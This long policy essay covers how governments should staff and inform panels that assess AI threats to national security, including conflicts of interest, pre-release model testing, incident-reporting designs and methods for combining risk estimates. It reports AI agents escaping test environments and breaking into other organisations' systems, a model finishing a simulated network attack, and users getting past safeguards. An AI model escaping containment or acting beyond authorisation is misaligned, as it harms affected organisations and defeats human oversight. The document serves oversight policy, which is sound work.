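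In 1945 officials decided when to ask the scientists for advice, and about what. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning. Ten days later a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago under James Franck proposed a demonstration in an uninhabited place instead and warned of an arms race. The four physicists considered the idea and reported on 16 June that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war. They added that they had no special competence in the political and military problems, but their technical answer supported a political recommendation the committee had already made. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, writes that the government created the panel partly to appease worried scientists, many of whom ended up disagreeing with it.

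The physicists may have been right about a demonstration, but once four people spoke for science, the officials could treat the question as settled while many scientists were still disputing it. The Super Intelligence Force, whose four leaders all trained as lawyers, has a similar structure now that it has asked PCAST for a study of the risks. A two-tier group can reduce the problem by letting the scientists raise their own questions and by sending their dissents to the upper tier along with the majority's answer. It also helps if members of the two tiers talk to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 1983 National Research Council report that recommended a clear distinction between assessing a risk and managing it, but did not recommend separate staffs because communication between them would suffer.

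### Tools against conflicts of interest

Disclosure requires members to list their shares, employers, consulting fees and grants. Colleagues can then give less weight to what a member says about a company that pays him, but he still has a conflict of interest.

Recusal means the member leaves the room when the subject touches that interest. This works well when a panel is judging one company's security. It works badly when the panel is judging whether AI threatens the country, because the answer affects every AI company and an employee of one would have to leave for the whole study. American ethics rules avoid this problem for some advisers by letting them work on general matters that affect their employer only as one of a class. That exception covers most of what a threat-assessment panel would discuss.

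Divestment requires members to sell their shares. An AI researcher's shares are often in a private company and may be hard to sell at short notice, and a member who sells them may still hope to work there later. The Frontier AI Taskforce partly addressed the second problem by applying the civil service's rules on outside jobs to its appointees when their terms ended.

American law also lets a department avoid much of the conflict-of-interest regime through how it classifies its advisers. A "special government employee" works for the government for up to 130 days a year, gives their own judgement, and commits a crime if they take part in certain matters that affect their finances. A "representative" speaks openly for an outside group, so those conflict rules don't apply. The Homeland Security notice made every member of the AI board a representative. That label is honest to some extent, since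 the head of Nvidia is plainly not a neutral judge of chip policy. Representatives suit a body that gathers the views of interested parties, but a government that wants to know whether those parties' products are dangerous needs members who speak only for themselves.

Party balance and academy nomination address bias in the person appointing members rather than in the members themselves. Congress used both for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates up to five members and the Senate confirms them. The law requires members to be respected experts in nuclear safety and allows at most three from the same party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose.

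A party cap limits how many allies a president can appoint, but it doesn't stop him from removing the other members. Axios reported that in January 2025 the White House told all three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has a similar cap, to resign or face dismissal. Opinions about AI also don't follow party lines closely, so three Republicans and two Democrats might all agree about loss of control. An academy's list makes it harder to appoint a donor or a friend, but academies mostly elect people late in their careers, for work they did before frontier models existed.

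### A board on the nuclear model

Hastings-Woodhouse applies the nuclear safety board's rules to AI. She considers a scenario in which the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence and runs it as a single project. A civilian board of technical experts would have the legal power to approve or block the training of larger models and their use inside the project. It would have more power than an advisory group or the nuclear board, whose recommendations the Department of Energy must answer but can reject. Her way of choosing members would work just as well for a board that only gave advice.

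The members would have to be able to find the flaws in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The project's technical teams would bring one to the board before each major step, such as starting a training run or giving a model access to new systems, and the step would need a supermajority. The proposal doesn't specify the number of seats. If there were five, with at most three from one party, requiring four votes would prevent the president's party from approving a dangerous step by itself, which it could do under a simple majority.

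The board would judge only technical safety, and other officials would decide how to use the technology against rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that these decisions overlap, because fear of falling behind can affect how much risk a member will tolerate.

She would look for candidates at CAISI, at the Pentagon's research and testing agencies, and at independent organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, such as METR and Redwood Research. This would give the board expertise without current company employees, but she doesn't discuss the risk that a board drawn mainly from this pool might have a narrow range of views. Many people in such organisations chose the work because they already thought the danger was serious, and they read one another's work and hire one another. Some of the organisations also do business with the companies. By her own account, OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned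 METR to evaluate their models.

### Choosing members by reputation

An alternative is to appoint distinguished machine-learning researchers, but Hastings-Woodhouse warns against treating a publication record as a qualification to judge catastrophic risk. She relies partly on a survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference, and about 10 per cent answered. Roughly two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

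Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. This claim is central to the argument about loss of control. Thirty-three per cent had at most heard of the "alignment problem", the general difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue human interests. Everyone knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms, but 41 per cent had at most heard of Markov random fields, a more specialised topic in their own subject. These gaps reflect specialisation, since most respondents did not work on AI safety.

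The survey is weaker evidence than its summaries suggest. Field writes in the abstract that 21 per cent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that familiarity strongly predicted how people saw the risk, but the correlation between knowing the term and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The direction of causation is also unclear, since people who worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and found no significant change in views. If ignorance were the main source of doubt, the warnings might have changed more views.

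The differences between professions matter more to someone choosing a panel. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average response to the claim that catastrophic risks are generally overstated was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. A panel of eight academics, two people from industry and two safety researchers, each with their group's average view, would average 3.04, almost exactly neutral. Replacing four of the academics with safety researchers would lower that to 2.47, about halfway from neutral to "disagree", without any new evidence. The safety researchers' averages are all whole sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them answered, so the real gap could be larger or smaller. Field also did the survey before the agent breakouts of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

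A general reputation in AI is weak evidence that a candidate has thought about whether AI is a national threat. A quiz on safety vocabulary would also be a poor filter, because it would favour people who are already worried. Officials would do better to ask what candidates have done, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or investigating a break-in, and then choose people with that experience who don't all agree.

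### Do only insiders know enough?

There is still a good case for appointing company staff, because they see models months before anyone else does. They knew about many of the agent breakouts of 2026 well before the public did, so a panel of outsiders meeting during that time would have relied on outdated information. In 2023 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that there was "no one in the government who could get it right".

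The British government took that remark as a challenge. Its technology department had one frontier AI researcher in June 2023, and the institute that grew out of the Taskforce had more than thirty technical researchers by May 2024. Some of the early recruits came from DeepMind and Microsoft. Former employees keep what they learned at a company but don't always stay loyal to it. Heidy Khlaaf led the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model, when she worked at OpenAI. She now argues that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions that belong to the public. But a former employee may hold a grudge, and what they know about unreleased models is out of date within a year or so.

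Insiders are also experts on only part of the question. A company engineer knows best how an agent got out of its test environment, but probably knows less than a grid operator about what happens if it gets into a control room, and less than an intelligence officer about who would want to send it there. Most of what only insiders know is factual, and they can provide it as witnesses. A panel can question them for as long as it likes, under whatever secrecy the company needs, without giving them a vote on the conclusion. This works only if the companies have to answer. If they can refuse, the government may have to give them a seat in exchange for their cooperation, and it should at least recognise that it is making this trade.

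### A panel of twelve

A government that wanted answers to the four questions at the end of the previous section could appoint a panel like this one.

| Seat | Reason for the seat |
|---|---|
| Chair: a retired judge or senior official with no stake in AI and no wish for another post | Can get ministers to read the report and can afford to annoy them |
| Evaluator who has tested frontier models for dangerous abilities | Knows what the tests measure and how a model might pass them misleadingly |
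| Researcher on loss of control | Can state the argument properly, which most AI experts have not studied |
| Machine-learning researcher who thinks such fears overstated | Makes the others defend each step of that argument |
| Engineer who left a frontier company within the past year | Knows how development works in practice and which questions to put to companies |
| Specialist in breaking into computer networks | Can judge whether a rival could steal the weights, and how an agent might spread |
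| Biologist with laboratory experience of pathogens | Knows which steps defeat novices even when they have good instructions |
| Engineer from a power or telephone network | Knows how quickly staff would notice a fault and how far it would travel |
| Intelligence analyst who follows foreign AI programmes | Can estimate what rivals are able to do and what they want |
| Economist who studies innovation | Can estimate how many months each safeguard would cost |
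| Statistician or risk analyst | Checks the probabilities and looks for hazards that everyone else left out |
| Civil liberties lawyer | Sees who would bear the harm, and what a remedy would do to people's rights |

Everyone on the panel would need the same clearance, or some members would have to trust others' accounts of evidence they couldn't see themselves. Cleared members needn't be officials. JASON, for example, is a group of academics who do classified studies for the US government. But vetting can take months, so a panel with a four-month deadline would have to start with people who already hold a clearance, which would narrow its range of members.

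An academy could propose several names for each scientific seat, and the government would choose among them. Members would serve as individuals for a fixed term, and a minister who dismissed one would have to give the legislature a written reason. A determined government could still dismiss a member, but it would be harder to do so quietly.

Twelve people working two days a week for 17 weeks would put in about 400 days in total. The 22 members of the Homeland Security board, meeting for a day each quarter, would have put in 88 days in a year. But none of the twelve could commit a company to anything, so the government would have to negotiate with the companies afterwards.

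The engineer who has just left a frontier company would be the hardest member to find. Four months may not be long enough to sell the company's shares, and a confidentiality agreement could stop the engineer from telling the other members what they most need to know. If the company won't waive the agreement, the government should give the seat to a second evaluator and call the company's current engineers as witnesses.

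## How the group gets its evidence

Advisory panels get most of their facts from government tests of models, reports by AI companies, intelligence on foreign programmes, and past incidents. In the United States, most of what federal officials know about unreleased models comes from companies that choose to share it.

### Testing a model before its release

An AI security institute is a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Before a release, a company gives the institute's staff access to a nearly finished model. The staff choose tasks that stand in for a danger, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and connect the model to the software it needs. They run each task several times, because the model can succeed once and fail the next time, and compare its success rate with those of earlier models. They may also test the model's safeguards by trying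 to trick it into doing what its makers trained it to refuse.

ExecutiveGov reports that developers frequently give CAISI, the American institute, versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Tests of these versions show what a rival state would gain by stealing the weights, since it could remove the safeguards. A panel that also wants to know what an untrained member of the public could get from the released product needs a separate set of results.

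In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. It averaged 22 steps overall and about 18 in the seven failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 overall.

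A panel could use this result to show that a model can complete a long attack without human help. It should put less weight on the 30 per cent success rate, because with only ten attempts, a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent would fit the result (the 95 per cent confidence interval). The simulated network also had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms, so the test can't show whether it would get into a bank's well-defended network. But someone with better tools or more computing power might get more out of the same model than the testers did. In the risk formula, the test helps estimate the chance that an attack on a weak target succeeds, but not how many people would try one or how much damage they would do.

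The American institute also needs help from other agencies, because the people who understand pathogens or nuclear material mostly work elsewhere in government. In November 2024, before it was renamed CAISI, it set up the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to bring them in. Government Technology's *Federal Task Force to Identify Implications of Evolving AI* lists the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's AI office, the National Institutes of Health and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency among the founding members. The members were to develop tests together and run joint exercises on cyber, biological, chemical, radiological and conventional military dangers.

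TRAINS continued after the change of administration. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* describes the taskforce as the way for evaluators from other agencies to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. The agreements allow classified testing, so panel members without a clearance may see only a summary of the results.

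President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second, classified line of testing. The order gave agencies until 1 August to develop a process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a framework through which a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. A developer can decline, because the order says that nothing in these provisions authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

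This could give the government an early look at the best hacking models, but it leaves gaps for a panel studying more than hacking. The threshold depends only on cyber skill, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens wouldn't qualify. "Up to 30 days" also sets no minimum, and two days would be too short to run many tests. The order has agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't mention advisory groups. The Super Intelligence Force should be able to get the results anyway, since its chair oversees the intelligence agencies. PCAST's outside scientists, who have to write the risk study, may have more trouble getting them.

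### What the companies have promised

A company knows things that no short test can reveal, such as how often an agent misbehaved during months of training. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the main attempt to get companies to look for such problems systematically. Its signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now represented by its owner, SpaceX.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keeps them from getting into technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems get fixed. Trump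 called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and creates no legal requirement.

On 3 December the administration and the companies set some dates, which CNA lists from the White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
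- Also by 31 January, the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The commitment to board reviews is worded more weakly than the rest, so a company that aimed to hold one but didn't would still have met the commitment. The timing is also tight, because the Force's 120 days end on 12 February. An auditor hired on 31 December would have 43 days to learn how a company works, test its controls and write something the Force could use.

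Even an audit finished on time might not reach the Force, because auditors report to the company's own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. If one auditor counted every unapproved network connection and another counted only successful break-ins, a panel couldn't tell which company had the better controls. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, which may eventually help.

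Still, Congress would have taken far longer than three months to set dates like these. The accord also gives a panel specific questions to ask each company in the first week of January: who its auditor is, what the auditor may examine, and whether the panel can read the findings. A refusal would be useful evidence, although the panel couldn't do much about it.

### Intelligence on foreign programmes

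Intelligence agencies can photograph a rival's data centres, trace its chip purchases, intercept its messages and recruit people inside its laboratories. This evidence gives a panel a fair idea of how much computing power a foreign programme has, and so of the largest model it could train from scratch. It is less useful for judging what the programme's models can do, because two laboratories with the same chips may get very different results, especially if one has stolen an American model's weights.

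Analysts made this kind of mistake about Germany's nuclear programme. The MAUD Committee had pointed to real German efforts to obtain heavy water. But in November 1944 an American scientific mission reached Strasbourg and found papers showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The heavy water was evidence that German physicists were working on nuclear energy, and Allied officials who feared the worst had assumed that they were making progress towards a bomb. A large new data centre in a rival country is just as ambiguous, because it could be used to train a frontier model or to serve video recommendations.

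Foreign models that anyone can download are easier to assess. Government testers can give them the same tasks as American ones, though they learn little this way about what a rival has not released.

Some of the best evidence about foreign programmes may come from American companies. In a distillation attack, for example, a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a competitor's model and trains its own model on the answers. The company under attack can look for this in its usage logs, while a spy abroad might never hear of it. Panels should therefore ask companies about foreign activity as well as about their own models. They should also ask the intelligence agencies which of their conclusions rest on what companies told them. Otherwise a panel could receive the same information from a company and an agency and mistake it for independent evidence from each.

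### Incidents, and who hears about them

Real incidents are direct evidence that AI agents can break into networks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that by the end of September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered other organisations' systems. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed test incidents.

The number of known incidents is less informative than it looks. If N incidents happen, people notice a share d of them, and they report a share r of those they notice, then

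reported incidents = N × d × r

Suppose that 40 agents break out in a year, staff notice half of the breakouts, and companies report a quarter of those. The panel hears of five. If a new rule then makes companies report every breakout their staff notice, the panel hears of 20, although the agents are no more dangerous. A minister who saw only the two totals would think the danger had quadrupled. For the same reason, Anthropic's four cases could mean that its controls were worse than other companies' or that its staff looked harder.

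CNA reports that Emil Michael updated the Force at its 12 November meeting on planned national standards, which would cover how AI developers disclose safety incidents and exchange cybersecurity information. The work was still under way, and his account included no deadline or penalty. California's Senate Bill 53 already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. An agent that broke into a company's servers without injuring or killing anyone wouldn't qualify on that ground.

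Operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure will soon have to report serious cyber incidents to the federal government. The proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to an official estimate cited in Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. They would have 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The final text went to the White House for review on 1 October. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the likely effective date, which is probably too late to help the Force.

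The rule will also give a panel only part of the evidence it needs, because it applies only to organisations whose own systems have been harmed. If an AI company's agent breaks into a hospital's systems, the hospital has to report the attack but may not know that the intruder was an AI agent. The company may know exactly what happened but not be required to report it.

### One finding under two reporting designs

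Two published designs would give a panel a steadier supply of facts. Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, which dates from 2024, copies how security researchers handle software flaws, where whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. The finder could be a company, a contractor, an outside researcher or a government tester. A government office, the coordinator, receives the report, judges how urgent it is and passes it to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can reduce the danger. The design aims to give defenders as much time as possible to respond, which works only while hostile actors don't know about the capability or can't get the model.

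*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a legal regime with three phases. Before releasing a frontier system, the developer would write a "national security case", a safety case arguing that the system poses no unacceptable danger to the country. After release, any event that weakens a claim in that case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would coordinate any emergency response. It could then investigate the cause, with access to the model and the company's documents, and order all relevant developers to improve their safety procedures.

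The definition of an incident is the most useful part of this proposal. Under Ortega's rule, the staff on duty compare an event with a list of claims that the company wrote months earlier. If they had to report anything that "could plausibly" cause serious harm, as in the OECD's definition of a hazard, they would have to guess which events qualify. Ortega's rule also covers near misses, which American nuclear plants already have to report. In 2024 one plant notified the regulator that a backup containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

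Suppose that on 1 March an evaluator at an AI company finds that an unreleased model takes control of the valves at a simulated water plant in 6 of 20 attempts. The company plans to release the model on 1 May.

Under coordinated disclosure, the company sends a report to the coordinator on 2 March. The coordinator passes it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose staff repeat the test. The manufacturer of the valve controllers starts work on a patch, and the company tightens the security around its weights. By mid-March, six weeks before the release, the coordinator could send the panel the original report and the agency's result. But somebody would have to add the panel to the distribution list, because the design sends reports to bodies that can act on them.

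Under Ortega's regime, the company doesn't have to notify anyone in March, because the duty starts when the public can use the system. It must still address the finding in its national security case, perhaps by claiming that safeguards stop people without hacking skills from getting this kind of help. On 10 June, its staff discover that a user with no such skills has got the model to produce a working attack on a water plant. This weakens the claim, so the company must tell the agency by 11 June. The agency warns the water companies, finds out how the user got past the safeguards, and orders every developer with the same weakness to fix it. The panel hears of the danger three months later than under coordinated disclosure, but it also learns what went wrong, and the company is legally required to report it.

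The main doubt about coordinated disclosure is whether anyone would send the March report. The design combined voluntary and mandatory reports, and built on a reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That order is now defunct, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* in the policy database AGORA, so without a new law the company could withhold the report. Trump's June order provided for a clearinghouse that resembles the coordinator, but it handles software flaws and doesn't collect reports on what models can do.

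Ortega's regime has a different weakness, because a company can report less by making fewer claims. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and require a minimum set of claims. Ortega also leaves open how strongly an event must count against a claim to "weaken" it. More seriously, the regime as written would have missed the agents that escaped from test environments in 2026, because those escapes happened outside public deployment. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too, and after the 2026 escapes that extension looks necessary.

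A government could adopt both rules, requiring reports of dangerous capabilities before release and of incidents at any stage, including testing. The panel would then get both the March and June reports. But some office would have to hold a list of the most dangerous things AI models can do, and that list would be a target for foreign spies.

### Liability and the 2015 law

Company lawyers have good reason to resist either design, because a company that reports that its agent broke into somebody's network comes close to confessing to a crime. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to get into computers illegally, including by "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". One of the Force's four leaders, Andrew Ferguson, runs an agency that can take companies to court. Sharing test results with a competitor could also raise antitrust questions.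 A tester might even break secrecy law by proving that a model could work out nuclear secrets.

The usual reply is a safe harbour, a legal promise that the authorities won't use a prompt and honest report against whoever made it. American aviation has had one since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty. The promise doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A safe harbour for AI would need similar limits, or a company could test its agents carelessly and escape the consequences by filing a report. The safe harbour could protect the report while still letting the owner of the damaged network sue over the break-in.

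The closest law AI companies now have for sharing evidence is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from liability, including antitrust liability, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

The law has lapsed at least twice but was in force in early December 2026. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. It expired again on 30 January 2026, and Congress renewed it on 3 February. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* notes that the February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry, but lawyers giving advice in October 2025 could not have relied on that. The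 current extension ends on 11 December 2026.

A longer renewal of the information sharing law is stalled in Congress. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House included a ten-year renewal in its annual defence bill, but the Senate's version has none. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants provisions against government pressure on online speech in return for his support.

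It isn't clear how much the uncertainty has reduced sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange information about attacks, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have put off organisations that were thinking of starting. This is only weak evidence that fear of liability matters less than lawyers suggest, because his members had already decided to share and the law was in force for most of the period.

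The protection also fits AI imperfectly. It plainly covers a warning about a software flaw that an agent exploited, because that is information about a cyber threat, but a company that reported that a model can help a novice grow a pathogen would not have this law's protection. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI needs but would "absolutely" benefit from an update that included distillation attacks. The House bill would add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. If Congress does nothing by 11 December, companies will have less legal protection for sharing information with the Force during the last nine weeks of its 120 days.

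## How a panel reaches a verdict

After a panel receives test results, company reports and intelligence, its members must decide what the evidence shows as a whole. An orderly panel describes one specific event, has its members separately estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and combines their estimates. It then states how confident it is, records who disagrees and why, and names the findings that would change its mind. The British government does the early steps partly in public, for risks ranging from floods to war.

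### Britain's National Risk Register

The Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The government published the current edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July. It covers 95 risks, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

Officials first write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill from an unknown pathogen. The likelihood score applies only to that scenario, so a milder pandemic would be more likely than the score indicates.

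The likelihood scale runs from 1 to 5. The previous edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register*, published in 2025, lists the corresponding percentages beside the wording that British intelligence analysts use.

| Score | Chance of the scenario | Analysts' wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Remote chance |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Remote chance |
| 3 | 1–5% | Remote chance |
| 4 | 5–25% | Highly unlikely |
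| 5 | Over 25% | Anything from "unlikely" to "almost certain" |

The percentage is the chance that the scenario happens at least once in five years. For malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, officials use two years because those threats change faster. They estimate the percentage for these risks by weighing an attacker's intent against the attacker's capability and the target's vulnerability.

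Impact also runs from 1 ("minor") to 5 ("catastrophic") and covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, lost services, economic damage and effects on international order. One of the new entries, a cyber attack on data centres, scores 4 for likelihood and 3 ("moderate") for impact. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes that impact as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

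Verbal descriptions of likelihood are less dependable than numbers. The 2026 guide calls the pandemic's 5–25 per cent chance "high", while the analysts describe the same range as "highly unlikely". Both labels make sense in their setting, since a 10 per cent chance is high for a catastrophe but low for rain. However, a minister who heard only the label could think the pandemic was either likely or unlikely.

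AI has no score of its own in this system. The UK government classes it as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. It assesses chronic risks by a separate method in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The officials responsible for each sudden, or "acute", risk must then show how AI affects it. According to the guide, AI can make cyber attacks faster and lower the skill they require.

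This works well for criminals with better tools, because cyber attacks are already on the list and AI changes how likely they are. It works less well for loss of control, which could be a sudden event that needs an emergency response, the Register's definition of an acute risk. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis answered a parliamentary question about whether the next edition would include such scenarios. He said that the government kept all risks under review and pointed to AI's existing place among the chronic ones (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The guide's account of what changed in July doesn't mention loss of control. Officials may have judged it too unlikely or failed to agree on a version of it. They may also have kept it classified, since the guide says the Register leaves out some highly sensitive areas.

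If officials did add an AI accident, it would count as non-malicious and get the five-year window. That seems wrong, because the shorter window is meant for threats that change quickly, and AI agents change at least as quickly as terrorist groups do.

"Scenario" also has another meaning in government. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes possible futures so that policymakers can test their plans against them. These futures don't need probabilities, and giving them any would be misleading, because each added detail makes a future less likely to happen exactly as written. A panel that wants a probability needs a short description of an event, specific enough that everyone could agree afterwards whether it had happened.

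### Five estimates of one catastrophe

Suppose a five-member panel estimates the probability of this invented event: within five years, an AI agent acting without authorisation cuts off electricity to at least five million people for a week, and at least a thousand of them die. The members write down their estimates privately so that nobody defers to the most senior member. The estimates are 1, 2, 5, 10 and 40 per cent.

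The median, the middle estimate, is 5 per cent. The mean is

(1 + 2 + 5 + 10 + 40) / 5 = 11.6 per cent

Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 40 per cent is odds of 0.667 and 1 per cent is odds of 0.0101. Multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root gives 0.0604, and converting back gives

0.0604 / 1.0604 ≈ 5.7 per cent

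The methods differ mainly in how they treat the estimate of 40 per cent. It makes up 40 of the 58 points in the total used to calculate the mean, more than the other four estimates combined. The median depends only on this estimate being above 5, so it would be the same if the member had said 6. Changing one estimate at a time shows how the methods differ.

| Change to the estimates | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
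|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 11.6% | 5.7% |
| Highest member says 80% instead of 40% | 5% | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| Lowest member says 0.01% instead of 1% | 5% | 11.4% | 2.3% |
| Highest member leaves the panel | 3.5% | 4.5% | 3.2% |

The geometric mean of odds reduces the effect of a high outlier but gives a lot of weight to an extremely low one. If one member answered zero, the result would be zero however worried the others were, so a panel that uses this method has to forbid that answer.

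The median is safest if the 40 per cent comes from a misunderstanding. But if the minister has no reason to trust any member more than another, the mean of 11.6 per cent is the better figure for deciding how much to spend on backup generators, because the mean reflects the one in five chance that the pessimist's figure is the one to plan on. The geometric mean makes more sense when each member has seen different evidence and none has obviously misread it.

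On the Register's scale, the mean and the geometric mean both score 4, although one is twice the other. The median falls exactly on the line between 3 and 4. The individual members range from the line between 2 and 3 up to a 5. The classification of the event matters too. If a hostile state had sent the agent, the Register would use two years, and with a constant yearly chance the conversion is

P(2 years) = 1 − (1 − P(5 years))^(2/5)

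This turns 5, 11.6 and 5.7 per cent into about 2.0, 4.8 and 2.3 per cent, all of which score 3. The panel would have reported a lower score with the same estimate of the yearly danger.

Before settling on a single number, the panel should find out why two of its members differ by a factor of forty. One way is to split the event into parts. Suppose the most worried member thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a rogue agent gets into the grid's control systems, and a 50 per cent chance that the staff then fail to stop it before the harm reaches the stated size (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). The least worried member puts these chances at 20 and 5 per cent (0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01). They differ fourfold about the break-in and tenfold about the staff. A timed drill at a power company could narrow the larger disagreement, and all five members could then estimate again.

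### Confidence, dissent and the next piece of evidence

Officials often confuse likelihood with confidence. A hydrologist with a century of river records might give a flood a 5 per cent chance and barely change that estimate after a wet year. The panel also gave the blackout 5 per cent, but one bad drill could triple its estimate. If the panel reports "five per cent, with low confidence; members ranged from 1 to 40", a minister can see that paying for the drill may be worth more than acting on the number.

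The dissent and its reason belong beside the main finding. A footnote recording that "one member took a more serious view" is almost useless to the minister. If the report records instead that she said 40 per cent because she expects the staff to fail half the time, the minister knows what to ask the power companies.

The panel can also agree in advance on how much new evidence should move it. The rule is

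new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the event is coming ÷ chance if it isn't)

Suppose the members agree that a bad drill would be four times as likely if the blackout is coming as if it isn't. A bad result would then raise their estimate of the chance of the blackout from 5 per cent to about 17 per cent. The factor of four is a judgement, but members who write it down before the drill will find it harder to explain the result away. They can also apply the rule to other panels' verdicts, which helps make sense of two American attempts to check the intelligence agencies by giving outsiders the same evidence.

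### Team B

In the mid-1970s the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed that the National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint assessment for the president, was underestimating the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. The board's chairman, George Anderson, proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford in August 1975. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, delayed this by asking the board to examine an estimate already in progress. The board found weaknesses in it and repeated the proposal in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability and Objectives* (1978) describes this history.

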